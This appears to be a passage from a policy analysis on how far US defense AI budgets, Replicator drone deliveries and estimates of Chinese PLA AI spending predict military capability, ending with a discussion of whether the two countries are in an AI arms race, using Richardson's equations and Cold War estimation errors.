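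Congress can also provide more than the Pentagon requests. The Pentagon requested nothing in 2026 under one research line for the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology. Congress added $140.0 million, including $40 million for mass production of longer-range drones.

Counting mandatory money can turn a cut into an increase. The R-1 table shows $645.9 million for Alpha-1 in 2026, exactly $250.0 million more than the regular appropriation, and the difference is presumably reconciliation money. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* put the Alpha-1 request at $582 million, which probably also includes mandatory money. Congress cut Alpha-1 by 10 percent on the regular appropriation alone, but with mandatory money included, Alpha-1 received 11 percent more than the Pentagon had requested.

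These cases suggest that a discretionary request for an established AI office is a fair guide to what it will receive that year. They offer little evidence about the 2027 request, because most of that money depended on reconciliation.

### Plans for later years

Justification books usually include planned amounts for the four years after the request, but for AI these amounts have been poor forecasts.

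The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows $208.8 million for the JAIC in 2020, followed by $34.1 million in each of the next four years. The identical amounts look like placeholders rather than planned spending. A year later the Pentagon asked for $290 million for 2021, though that figure also covers operating costs.

Spending pledges by senior officials did not help much in predicting capability. Potomac Officers Club's *Defense Secretary Says JAIC to Get $1.5B in Next Five Years* reports that Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, pledged an average of $300 million a year to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The Pentagon merged the center into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in February 2022, before anyone could check whether Austin had kept his pledge. In August 2025, it placed the CDAO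 under the official in charge of research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The CDAO's own plans predicted its later budget requests no better. In 2023 it planned $595.9 million for its development line in 2025, then requested 38 percent less. In 2024 it planned $380.9 million for 2026, then requested 98 percent less, or $9.2 million. Most of that drop probably reflects the shift of money to Alpha-1 described earlier. Together, the two lines' 2026 request was 18 percent above the plan. The comparison is rough because Alpha-1 already had a smaller line of its own, but it shows that forecasts are much more accurate when they follow the work as it moves between budget lines.

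For the CDAO's military intelligence line, HigherGov lists a plan of $40.8 million for 2026, but the line was empty that year.

Funding for the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, which connects sensors and weapons and uses AI to process their data, fell and then rose. Congress cut the program sharply in 2021. The Air Force requested $203.8 million the next year, far less than the original vision required, according to C4ISRNET's *Congress dealt ABMS a blow, but experts see progress that could help*. By 2024, the budget books listed $500.6 million for the program. A forecaster who extended the trend from 2021 would have expected the program to keep shrinking.

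### From appropriation to working system

Money that Congress has appropriated can sit unused for a long time. The Pentagon had obligated only half of its 2025 reconciliation money after almost a year. It also initially committed 1 percent of the ceiling in its agreement with OpenAI.

The Pentagon also had no department-wide guidance for buying AI when GAO reviewed it in 2023, although 13 private companies could describe what they look for in an AI purchase. All four of GAO's recommendations were still open in its 2025 updates. Many offices buy AI without common guidance, which gives forecasters less reason to expect equal spending to produce equal results.

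The Pentagon's Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve paid for field tests of promising technology, not only AI. Nine of its first 23 projects were mature enough for the armed services to develop further or produce, according to Hicks and Sherman. They consider this 39 percent success rate good, which is reasonable for experiments, but about six in ten projects stopped after the Pentagon had paid for the test.

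For AI in particular, the best available evidence is a judgment. In a 2020 companion to their budget study, Konaev and colleagues wrote that many of the military's AI and autonomy projects would never reach fruition. They expected others to fail to scale, or to be fielded but little used. They did not estimate how many projects would end each way, and nobody seems to have counted since.

### Replicator's thousands of drones

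Replicator is the best public test of whether spending produces equipment on time, because the Pentagon announced a quantity and a deadline in advance. In August 2023 Hicks promised that within 18 to 24 months the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in battle. In March 2024 she put the cost at about $1 billion over two years.

Public evidence suggests that Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline. T.S. Allen, who ran the effort at DIU until the summer of 2025, said his team had delivered hundreds and had "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger* (2025). DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon for Replicator's current status and cost but received neither. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number of drones is classified.

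Replicator's supporters dispute that it failed. Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reported Allen's view that the goal was on track when he left. Hicks and Sherman write that the Pentagon may have reached the goal in the months after the deadline, but that they cannot confirm it. On the evidence available, a forecaster who believed the announcement would have correctly expected the drones but expected them too soon.

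Bill Greenwalt, an outside military analyst, made a better prediction. In October 2023 testimony to a House committee, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he said the Pentagon's acquisition system was "simply not capable" of meeting such timelines, except in very limited circumstances. He based this on how the Pentagon usually buys things, which in this case was a better guide than the size of the budget.

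Late budgets may explain part of the delay. Congress passed the 2024 appropriations six months into the fiscal year and never passed regular ones for 2025, so the Pentagon operated under a stopgap law for all of that year. Hicks had planned on a nearly normal budget process. The initiative's founders have an interest in blaming Congress, but the dates are public record.

Hicks and Sherman also disclose that officials deliberately obscured Replicator's funding, which weakens every estimate based on public documents. The 2024 appropriations law contained "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, spread over several budget lines. The Pentagon and Congress had agreed to publish only an approximate figure, smaller than the real total, and not to identify the lines, because identifying them would have shown China which kinds of drones were coming.

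The $1 billion may also be incomplete, because Hicks told the offices that nominated a second group of systems to fund those systems themselves, except for shared software. Outsiders therefore can't work out what a Replicator drone cost. Dividing $1 billion by 500 systems gives $2 million each, and by 3,000 gives about $333,000, but either average would combine small drones for infantry companies with long-range weapons.

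### From equipment to military effect

Delivered equipment may still be unsuited to the war it is meant for. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Replicator's systems have enough range to be useful in the western Pacific and can operate in its weather. The Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of such questions in July 2024. The commander of US forces in the region said in December 2025 that they were exercising with Replicator "in secure spaces", so the best evidence about its usefulness is probably not public.

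The number of systems also matters. Observers estimate that Ukraine has used as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month against Russia. At that rate, a stock of 500 would last less than two days. Some of Replicator's systems are larger and more capable than the typical Ukrainian drone, so the comparison shows only how far hundreds of systems fall short of the mass the Pentagon had in mind.

Military spending has produced the intended capability before, in a program unrelated to AI. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought tens of thousands of vehicles built to survive roadside bombs. Casualties among troops riding in them were about 75 percent lower than in the Humvees they had used before. But the program used only proven technology, and it had almost unlimited money and the defense secretary's constant attention. Hicks and Sherman cite a former program manager who thought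 most programs could never match those conditions. Spending predicts capability well when the technology already works and the main question is how many units to buy.

### AI built with other people's money

The military usually pays for most of the development of a missile or a ship, so its budget helps predict how good the product will be. Private companies now build the strongest AI models mainly for other customers, and the Pentagon pays for access. Defense budgets can't predict the ability of these models in the same way, because that ability depends on spending that no defense budget contains.

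Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would invest about $80 billion that fiscal year in data centers for AI. That is about 44 times the $1.8 billion the Pentagon requested for AI in fiscal 2024, and well above the $46.0 billion it wants for AI computing in 2027, which Congress has not granted. Microsoft's data centers also serve ordinary cloud customers, so the two kinds of spending aren't identical. Even if the Pentagon spent the full value of a $200 million agreement with an AI company, that would equal 0.25 percent of Microsoft's planned investment for the year.

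The Pentagon has long expected to borrow from industry in this way. The JAIC's first budget exhibit describes its work as inserting "commercial AI into existing programs of record". More of the capability now comes from the commercial product.

Budget documents contained little sign of the Pentagon's turn to language models. HigherGov summarizes the CDAO's 2024 request, published in March 2023, as work on data quality, decision support, computing for tests and similar tasks. Its summary of the 2025 request adds staff training and a shared data platform. Neither summary mentions language models. Yet in June 2025 the Pentagon signed its agreement with OpenAI using 2025 research money. A short commercial summary can leave things out, and the money may have come from a different budget line. But Hicks and Sherman describe planning, budgeting and appropriating as a two-year cycle, which makes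 it hard to budget for a product that companies update every few months.

Capability can also change after a purchase even if spending does not. If a supplier replaces its model with a better one at the same subscription price, the Pentagon gains capability without spending more. If the price of using a model halves every year, a flat $10 million budget buys eight times as much use after three years. The opposite risk arose in 2026, when the government's ban on Anthropic threatened access to models that the Pentagon had already paid to adapt.

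Falling prices also affect hardware, such as the cheap attack drones the Pentagon plans to buy. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the plan starts with 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, for $150 million. By the last of four rounds, the order would be 150,000 drones at $2,300 each, or $345 million. Spending would rise 2.3-fold while the number of drones rose fivefold, so an analyst who used spending to measure strength would miss more than half of the increase.

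Total AI spending is therefore a weak predictor of how good a military's models are. Money still matters for the work around the model, such as providing secure computing, cleaning data, training users and testing. Two armed forces with the same model could get very different results, partly because their budgets differ.

### What budgets do predict

Budgets are much more useful for physical systems, which need factories, parts and trained crews. The Pentagon has to ask for the money well before delivery and often states what it intends to buy.

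In the 2026 request, for example, Defense One found a new Air Force program for small offensive drones that can operate despite heavy jamming and are meant mainly for reconnaissance. The Air Force also requested $789 million for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, its planned uncrewed jet. These budget lines showed what kinds of aircraft the Air Force wanted, long before any unit had them.

The amounts planned for later years are less reliable. Defense One put planned spending on the uncrewed jet at about $28 billion by 2029, while the Brennan Center report on the business of military AI gives $9 billion through the same year. Either number could mislead someone estimating how many aircraft the Air Force will have.

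Large programs can also be hard to find. The Navy's biggest autonomy effort, the MQ-25 refueling drone, had no line of its own in the 2026 request, partly because its components were spread across other programs. An analyst checking for cancellations might have reported that the Navy had dropped it.

Delivery targets are the most valuable information for a forecaster, and they often come from announcements that accompany the budget. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a Pentagon goal of having uncrewed systems in every Army division by the end of 2026. The Army's 2027 request describes a family of small drones matched to units of different sizes, from the squad up. The first round for the cheap attack drones was to run from February to July 2026 with 12 suppliers, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "hundreds of thousands" by 2027.

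These targets are precise enough to prove wrong, which is an advantage over a dollar total. After Replicator, the quantity seems plausible eventually, but the date seems optimistic. Congress can delay the money, and a new supplier's first production run can go badly. Forecasters should also check whether "delivered" means that a company has shipped the drones or that trained units can use them.

### Choosing a record for each question

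No forecasting tournament or study appears to have scored predictions of military AI capability made from defense budget data. The cases above are a poor substitute for such a test because there are fewer than ten of them, and most concern organizations that became known for growing quickly or missing a target.

Anyone who wants to build a forecasting track record needs questions with public answers. A question written in 2023, such as "Will Replicator field 2,000 systems by August 2025?", would have had a clear number and date, but it would still have no official answer because the Pentagon classified the count. The R-1 table will settle a question about next year's request for a named program element, but the question should specify how it resolves if the Pentagon renames or splits the element.

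The lead times in the table are rough estimates based on the cases above.

| Type of question | Most useful record | Typical lead time | Main reason forecasts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program starts | Justification books and the R-1 table | 6 to 12 months before new money arrives | An old program under a new name looks like a start |
| Quantities fielded | Announced purchase plans, checked against contract awards and delivery reports | A few months to two years | Deadlines slip, and the count may be classified |
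| Model ability | Tests of commercial models, plus evidence of military access to them | Little or none from budgets | The Pentagon often buys a model after it exists |
| Battlefield effect | Independent test reports, exercises and use in combat | Little or none | Useful evidence usually comes after the fighting, or stays secret |

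## Comparing the United States with China, and looking for a race

Officials and journalists often compare the Pentagon's AI spending with China's, and some treat the two sums as evidence of an arms race. China publishes no total for military AI and no equivalent of the Pentagon's budget justification books. Researchers have estimated its spending from a finance ministry report and from notices of small purchases. Their estimates range from about $300 million a year to a few billion dollars.

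### What China publishes

The Chinese government announces one defense total each March. For 2026 it was about 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.9 billion), 7 percent more than in 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, last gave a detailed breakdown for 2017, when equipment took more than 41 percent of the budget. The PLA doesn't say how it divides the equipment money.

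Analysts disagree even about China's total defense spending. The official figure for 2024 was $232 billion. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, arrived at $471 billion after adding spending outside the official budget and adjusting for Chinese prices. They also criticized other analysts' claims of $700 billion. One percent of the total, if spent on AI, would be $2.3 billion by the lowest of these figures and $7.0 billion by the highest.

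Purchase notices are the most detailed public records. The PLA publishes them to get offers from companies it doesn't already know. IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent* reported that the PLA opened a procurement website in January 2015, partly to help private companies enter the defense market. The PLA doesn't need a public notice to order another destroyer from a state-owned shipyard that has built them for decades, so the notices lean toward things a commercial company can sell, such as software, servers and small drones.

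### An estimate from unexplained money

CSET's first estimate didn't use the notices at all. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, began with the finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which show 832.7 billion yuan of government spending on science and technology. Specific line items cover 523.9 billion yuan of that. Acharya and Arnold treated the other 308.8 billion as possibly military, as earlier scholars had done, and then made two assumptions:

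308.8 billion yuan × 60% = 185 billion yuan for defense research and development

185 billion yuan × 1% to 10% = 1.8 billion to 19 billion yuan for AI

At the exchange rate they used, that is $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion. The 60 percent figure comes from a study of Chinese spending in 2011. The range of 1 to 10 percent comes from civilian research, because no public source shows how the PLA divides its research money. Grants for basic research suggested an AI share of 1 to 3 percent. In a sample of funding calls for applied research, 22 of 594 projects counted as AI under a strict test, and 85 did under a looser one that also included robotics and "smart" systems.

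The true defense figure could be below the low end of the range, because that end assumes that all of the unexplained money is military, which Acharya and Arnold consider highly unlikely. If only half of it were military, the same arithmetic would give about $130 million. They attached "very low certainty" to the defense figure and urged readers to treat it only as a rough order of magnitude.

Even an order-of-magnitude estimate of Chinese government spending on AI was useful in 2019. In 2018, a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, said that China's spending on AI systems would grow from $12 billion in 2017 to at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson didn't explain the method or say that this was government money, but commentators compared the figures with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned to spend on AI research. Acharya and Arnold estimated that the Chinese government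 spent $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion on civilian and military AI research combined.

### From 343 contracts to $1.6 billion

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) draws on 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies posted between the end of March and the start of December 2020, including 18,354 public contracts for equipment. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. They removed 180 after a closer look, since "learning", for example, had also matched contracts for military education. That left 343, or 1.9 percent of the equipment contracts.

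Most of these contracts were small. The 205 with a published price averaged $240,000, and the largest was worth $3 million. To estimate a national total, the researchers applied the 1.9 percent to the PLA's equipment budget, which they put at $86 billion, and concluded that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

This step is weak because 1.9 percent is a share of the number of contracts, not their value. The data included contracts for ball bearings and toilet seats, and nobody knows whether an AI contract costs more or less than the average. If the contracts without a price were worth as much on average as the others, the 343 AI contracts were worth about $82 million over eight months, or $123 million a year. The estimate is 13 times that, so nearly all of it is extrapolated.

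The result also depends heavily on which share the analyst picks. CSET found that about one in 20 contracts awarded by the PLA's five main service branches related to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), Datenna, a company that sells data on China, searched more than 850,000 records for two Chinese words meaning "smart" and "intelligence" and flagged only 1,617 tenders, fewer than one in 500.

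| Share applied to the $86 billion equipment budget | Percent | Implied AI spending, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Datenna's flagged tenders among all its records since 2020 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CSET's AI contracts among all public contracts | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| The same, for the five service branches only | About 5 | 4.3 |

CSET calls its $1.6 billion figure a floor because the most expensive projects are probably classified and the figure excludes research spending. Both points are reasonable, but the extrapolation behind the figure could be far too high, so actual spending could still be below $1.6 billion.

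CSET then used the $1.6 billion and the $2.7 billion ceiling from 2019 as the ends of a range, and described the PLA's AI spending as "roughly equivalent" to the US military's. But the lower number is for buying equipment and the upper one is for research two years earlier. If both were right, it would make more sense to add them.

### Award notices from 2023 and 2024

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined newer notices in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, mainly to find out who supplies the PLA. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defense work. The researchers selected candidate notices by keyword, then classified each one twice, once with a second keyword list and once with an OpenAI language model. A person resolved any disagreements between the two.

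The final dataset contained 2,857 AI-related awards from January 2023 to December 2024. The 2,090 with a published value totaled $535.5 million, an average of $256,000, close to the 2020 average. The definition of "AI-related" was broad and covered virtual reality, data labeling and any hardware that "may incorporate" AI, though not medical equipment.

At least 1,560 organizations won an award. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that won two or more and found that almost three-quarters were companies that report no state ownership. But 11 of the top 15 winners were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defense sector. The list of suppliers is the most valuable part of the study because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the total budget.

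The evidence of growth is weaker. The number of awards made between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although the study gives 16. Their value rose 12.5 percent, to $183.2 million. The researchers couldn't compare full years because part of the data for early 2023 was missing. They nonetheless conclude that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI purchases. It may well have, but a single comparison of eight-month periods can't distinguish a lasting trend from a temporary increase.

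The total is almost the same as the $557 million that the Pentagon committed in Brookings' second batch of contracts, covered earlier, but the two figures aren't comparable. CSET's Chinese list includes drones and robots that Brookings' narrower search would have missed.

### Newer research and shrinking access

In February 2026, CSET published *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets, and most had short deadlines, often three to six months. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They chose not to count requests by technique or military task, because many were too vague or covered more than one.

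CSET's data for the same two years contain more than three times as many requests as awards. Some requests presumably led to nothing, and others to awards that the PLA never announced. In October 2025, Reuters had a similar problem when it followed up on tenders for the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. It found demand for Chinese chips among PLA affiliates but could not verify all the tenders that other researchers had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

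*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes notices from as late as 2025 and mentions hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. One PLA laboratory wanted 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US law bars from export to China. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that such notices don't reveal how much US hardware the PLA uses.

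Researchers could still get notices in 2026, but access has narrowed. Probasco and colleagues write that the requests they studied are no longer online, and they leave out references to individual documents, partly because the material is sensitive. CSET had posted its raw contract data from 2020 for anyone to check, but outsiders can't repeat the newer work in the same way.

Chinese authorities have also tightened control over other sources. In 2023 Fox News relayed a Wall Street Journal finding that China had restricted foreign access to its databases, partly because of US think tank research on military-civil fusion. The South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets* reports that the PLA dropped a tendering company that had sent procurement information by email and the messaging app WeChat. *China's Thickening Information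 Fog* (Victor, 2024), an article for intelligence professionals, describes open sources on China as increasingly hard to gather.

If the PLA publishes fewer notices each year, a count of AI notices could fall while purchases rise. The total number of notices is also unclear. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* puts the number posted on the PLA's platform at around 25,000 a day, whereas CSET's 2020 collection works out to about 270 a day. The platform may have grown greatly, or the two counts may cover different things.

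### Why a ratio is unsafe

Most readers want one number comparing China's military AI investment with that of the United States. The table shows how the ratio between the two around 2020 varies with the estimates an analyst uses.

| Comparison | China, $ billion | United States, $ billion | China as a multiple of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamieson's forecast against the Pentagon's reported research plan | 70 | 4 | 17.5 |
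| CSET's 2021 range against US spending on AI alone | 1.6–2.7 | 0.8–1.3 | 1.2–3.4 |
| CSET's 2021 range against US spending on AI and autonomy | 1.6–2.7 | 2.5–4.8 | 0.3–1.1 |
| Acharya and Arnold against the Pentagon's reported research plan | 0.3–2.7 | 4 | 0.1–0.7 |

The two middle rows use the same Chinese estimate and differ only in whether the US estimate includes autonomous systems. The US estimate should include them, because 121 of CSET's 343 Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. With them included, the United States was probably ahead, though the ranges overlap.

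The estimates also use different kinds of records. US estimates start from budget requests, which include the large programs, while Chinese estimates start from leftover sums in a national account or from purchases worth a few hundred thousand dollars.

Price differences also distort the comparison. A Chinese engineer usually costs less than an American one, so a dollar converted into yuan at the market rate buys more engineering in China. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity, an exchange rate based on what the same goods cost in each country. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, puts 2025 defense spending at $954 billion for the United States and $336 billion for China, a ratio of 2.8 at market rates. *Allies surpassed the US in military budget purchasing power last year* (Höller, 2026) puts the United States at more than 20 percent of world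 military spending and China at 12.7 percent. Those shares appear to be adjusted for purchasing power, and they imply a ratio of about 1.6.

The right correction for AI could go the other way. In a companion commentary, *China's Defense Spending* (2024), Fravel and colleagues point out that some technologies cost China more than they cost the United States, because of trade barriers or the expense of learning to make them. Advanced AI chips are probably an example, since US export controls restrict their sale to China.

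Without knowing how the PLA divides its military AI spending between people and hardware, an analyst can't tell whether to adjust an estimate of that spending up or down to reflect US prices. Suppose China spends $1 billion, half on engineers at half the US price and half on chips at 1.5 times the US price. At US prices, the engineers are worth $1 billion and the chips $333 million, for a total of $1.33 billion. If the whole sum went to chips, it would be worth only $667 million.

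Civilian money is hard to assign too. Chinese governments invest in technology companies through "guidance funds", which resemble state-backed venture capital. Acharya and Arnold identified 48 funds that might invest in AI, with announced targets totaling $628 billion. The funds had probably raised no more than a third of that, would invest it over several years, and covered many other industries. The researchers' generous estimate for AI in 2018 was $2 billion to $8 billion, and little of that was for research. In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) likewise found it unclear how much of China's announced AI money was actually being spent.

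Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* concludes that China's governments probably spend more on AI than US federal and state governments do, while US private investment is far larger than China's. A comparison of defense budgets leaves out most of this money, and even a correct spending ratio would be weak evidence of capability.

### Richardson's equations

A race requires more than two large budgets. Each side has to be spending because of what the other spends. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, put this idea into mathematics in work that appeared after his death as *Arms and Insecurity* (1960). Applied to military AI, his equations are:

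dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = mx − by + h

Here x is yearly US spending on military AI and y is China's. The term dx/dt is the rate at which US spending changes, roughly its increase from one year to the next. The reaction coefficient k measures how strongly the United States responds to China's spending. If k is 0.5, each $1 billion that China spends adds $0.5 billion to the yearly increase in US spending. The restraint coefficient a measures how much harder further increases become as a government's own burden grows. Richardson called g "grievance", and it includes every reason to spend that doesn't depend on the rival's budget. For China, the corresponding coefficients are m for reaction and b for restraint, and h is grievance.

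Suppose a, b, g and h all equal 1. If neither country reacts to the other, so that k and m are 0, both settle at $1 billion a year. If k and m are 0.5, they settle at $2 billion, and if k and m are 0.9, at $10 billion. If k and m exceed 1, spending grows without limit. In general, this happens when the product of the two reaction terms, k × m, is greater than the product of the two restraint terms, a × b.

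"Arms race" can mean that each side reacts to the other, or that spending is out of control. Two countries can react to each other while keeping their spending under control.

No published study appears to have estimated these equations for military AI, and the data wouldn't support it. An analyst would need many years of comparable figures to estimate the three unknowns for each country. CSET's estimates for China cover 2018, part of 2020, and most of 2023 and 2024, and use a different method each time. Every few years, the Pentagon also changes what its totals include.

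Total defense budgets offer longer series, but China's is too smooth to show whether it reacts to American spending. According to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, Chinese defense spending grew from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025 after inflation, an average of about 7.4 percent a year. The official budget has risen by close to 7 percent in each of the last several years, whatever the United States did. To detect a reaction, an analyst needs years in which one side's spending changed unexpectedly, and can then check whether the other side followed.

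US military spending fell 7.5 percent in 2025 while China's rose 7.4 percent, according to SIPRI. If each country were simply reacting to the other, their spending would be expected to move in the same direction. But these figures are a weak test for a race because governments plan budgets long in advance and the US decline is "likely to be short-lived," as SIPRI's Nan Tian put it in Ukrainska Pravda's *US, China and Russia are world's top military spenders, SIPRI reports* (2026).

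Chinese officials deny that they are reacting to the United States. Military spokesman Zhang Xiaogang said in March 2026 that the government coordinates defense with economic growth, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). *China’s Defense Budget Keeps Growing While Economy Contracts* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, objects that defense spending is set to rise much faster than the economy. If so, Zhang's account is incomplete. But China's own ambitions, which belong in h, could raise defense's share of the economy as easily as a response to the United States, which belongs in m.

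### How errors hide a reaction

Even if someone assembled a long series of estimates for China, random errors in it would make the US reaction look weaker than it was.

Say the true k is 0.5 and the analyst compares changes in US spending with China's estimated spending, leaving out the other terms for simplicity. Statisticians measure variation by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let China's real spending have a variance of 4, and let random mistakes in the estimates add a variance of 6. The estimates then have a variance of 10, and only 40 percent of it is real. The United States responds only to the real part, so the analyst will find, on average:

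0.5 × 4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 0.2

In years when the estimate is mistakenly too high, US spending doesn't rise to match, which lowers the apparent response per dollar. More years of equally bad data make the answer more precise but leave it at 0.2.

An analyst who measured a reaction of 0.2 and knew that 40 percent of the variation was real could divide 0.2 by 0.4 to recover the true reaction, 0.5. Nobody knows that percentage for Chinese military AI. If it were 80 percent, the true reaction would be 0.25, and if it were 20 percent, 1.0.

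This can change whether a race appears stable. If the true reactions are 1.1 and the restraints are 1 on both sides, the product of the reactions is 1.21, which exceeds the product of the restraints, so spending grows without limit. But if only 40 percent of the variation in each side's measured spending is real, the measured reactions would be 0.44 and their product about 0.19, and the race would look comfortably stable. This calculation optimistically assumes that the analyst gets the restraints right, when errors in a country's own spending distort those as well.

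### How a fashion for labels imitates one

Errors that move together have the opposite effect. In the example below, both countries spend a constant $2 billion a year on AI, so neither is reacting to the other. Officials at first describe only half of this work as AI. US officials then begin applying the label to more of it, and Chinese officials do the same a year later.

| Year | Real spending, each country | US spending labeled AI | Chinese spending labeled AI |
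|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Each increase in the US column appears in the Chinese column one year later, dollar for dollar. An analyst would report a strong Chinese reaction when there was none. US budget books contain a lot of relabeling, and Chinese officials have similar incentives to relabel, since Xi Jinping has urged the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", its term for adopting AI.

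Real spending can also rise on both sides for a shared reason. In March 2025 a PLA unit asked for a cybersecurity training system that could work with DeepSeek's models, and in June the Pentagon signed its first agreement with OpenAI. Both sides could have acted because capable language models had come on the market, rather than in response to each other. In Richardson's equations, this would be a rise in both g and h.

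Nobody seems to have run the same search on the contracts of armed forces outside the rivalry, such as Brazil's. If their AI purchases rose at the same pace, fashion or better technology would be a more likely explanation than a race.

### Two Cold War revisions

Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, argues that today's disputes over Chinese defense spending closely resemble those over Soviet spending, and that the US government should train economists to do this kind of estimating again. The Cold War record supports the comparison, but it also shows that estimates can change a lot even when the military forces haven't.

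In the late 1950s, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to build intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In June 1961, the main intelligence estimate still put the number of operational Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. By September, analysts had lowered it to 10 to 25 because they had studied new evidence, including satellite photographs, not because the Soviets had dismantled any launchers.

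The missile gap also shows why it is hard to test statistically whether one country's spending reacts to a rival's. Governments respond to what they believe about a rival, so a mistaken estimate can change a budget. If Pentagon planners had believed Jamieson's estimate of $70 billion, it would explain their behavior better than the true figure. A researcher should therefore record what officials believed at the time as well as the best later estimate.

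In 1976 the CIA made an equally large revision in the other direction, roughly doubling its estimate of what Soviet defense cost in rubles. This raised the estimated burden from 6–8 percent of the Soviet economy to 11–13 percent. The estimate rose mostly because the agency had learned that Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had assumed, while its count of the weapons barely changed. If anything, the revision made Soviet industry look less efficient, but a headline about doubled spending gave a very different impression.

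An analyst who joined the CIA's old estimates of Soviet military spending to its revised ones would see spending double in a single year. US defense budgets rose in the following years, so the analyst could easily mistake the CIA's correction for the start of an arms race.

News coverage of Chinese AI spending has already shifted in a similar way. In 2019 the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* reported Acharya and Arnold's results. Two years later the newspaper reported that China's military could be spending as much as the United States on AI, or more. Both stories fairly summarized CSET's work at the time. The difference between them came mostly from a new method and a narrower US figure, and is not evidence of a surge in Chinese spending.

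### Is there a race?

Those who see an AI arms race, including the Pentagon in its 2027 budget overview, usually cite growth and large totals. CSET's *The AI race* (2026) describes a February newspaper article that discusses the military contest alongside rising US spending proposals. Chinese state media also compare the two countries. China Daily's *Defense budget pegged at 1.91t yuan, up 7%* compares China's increase with a US budget of more than $900 billion, much of which the article says is for efforts aimed at China.

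Growth on one side isn't enough to show a race, and most of the US growth is still only a budget request. The best evidence of Chinese growth is a 12.5 percent rise in the value of published awards, but those awards cover a tiny part of the budget, and the figure compares only two years.

Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI took less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, far too little for an arms race in the usual sense of an abnormally fast military buildup. MIT Technology Review noted that, in the 2019 CSET figures, most Chinese government money for AI seemed to go to civilian research, which contradicted the popular story that China was racing ahead in military AI.

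Scharre's argument now holds up only in part. The 2027 request for AI and joint command and control is 4 percent of the department's full budget request, but still just under 1 percent without the computing infrastructure. If Congress funds the data centers, critics of the arms race idea will have to argue that shared computing isn't really an arms purchase, which would be a reasonable position.

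Political scientists have tried to identify arms races with a spending threshold. In a 1983 study, Paul Diehl counted an arms race only when both rivals' military spending grew by an average of at least 8 percent a year for three years. Total US and Chinese spending did not meet that threshold in 2025, because China's growth fell just short and US spending shrank. The test can't be applied to AI spending alone because no Chinese data series is long enough.

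Andrew Lohn raised a separate objection in a September 2026 report for CSET, arguing that winning an AI race guarantees no military benefit unless a country knows how to turn better AI into an advantage. His argument is compatible with a race taking place, and it may be a good reason not to join one.

The stated purposes of the purchases are better evidence of rivalry than the amounts. Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for ways to detect US naval forces and counter US space systems. The Pentagon hid Replicator's budget lines from China. Each side is buying some of its AI with the other in mind, but the spending records can't show whether either would buy less if the other bought less.
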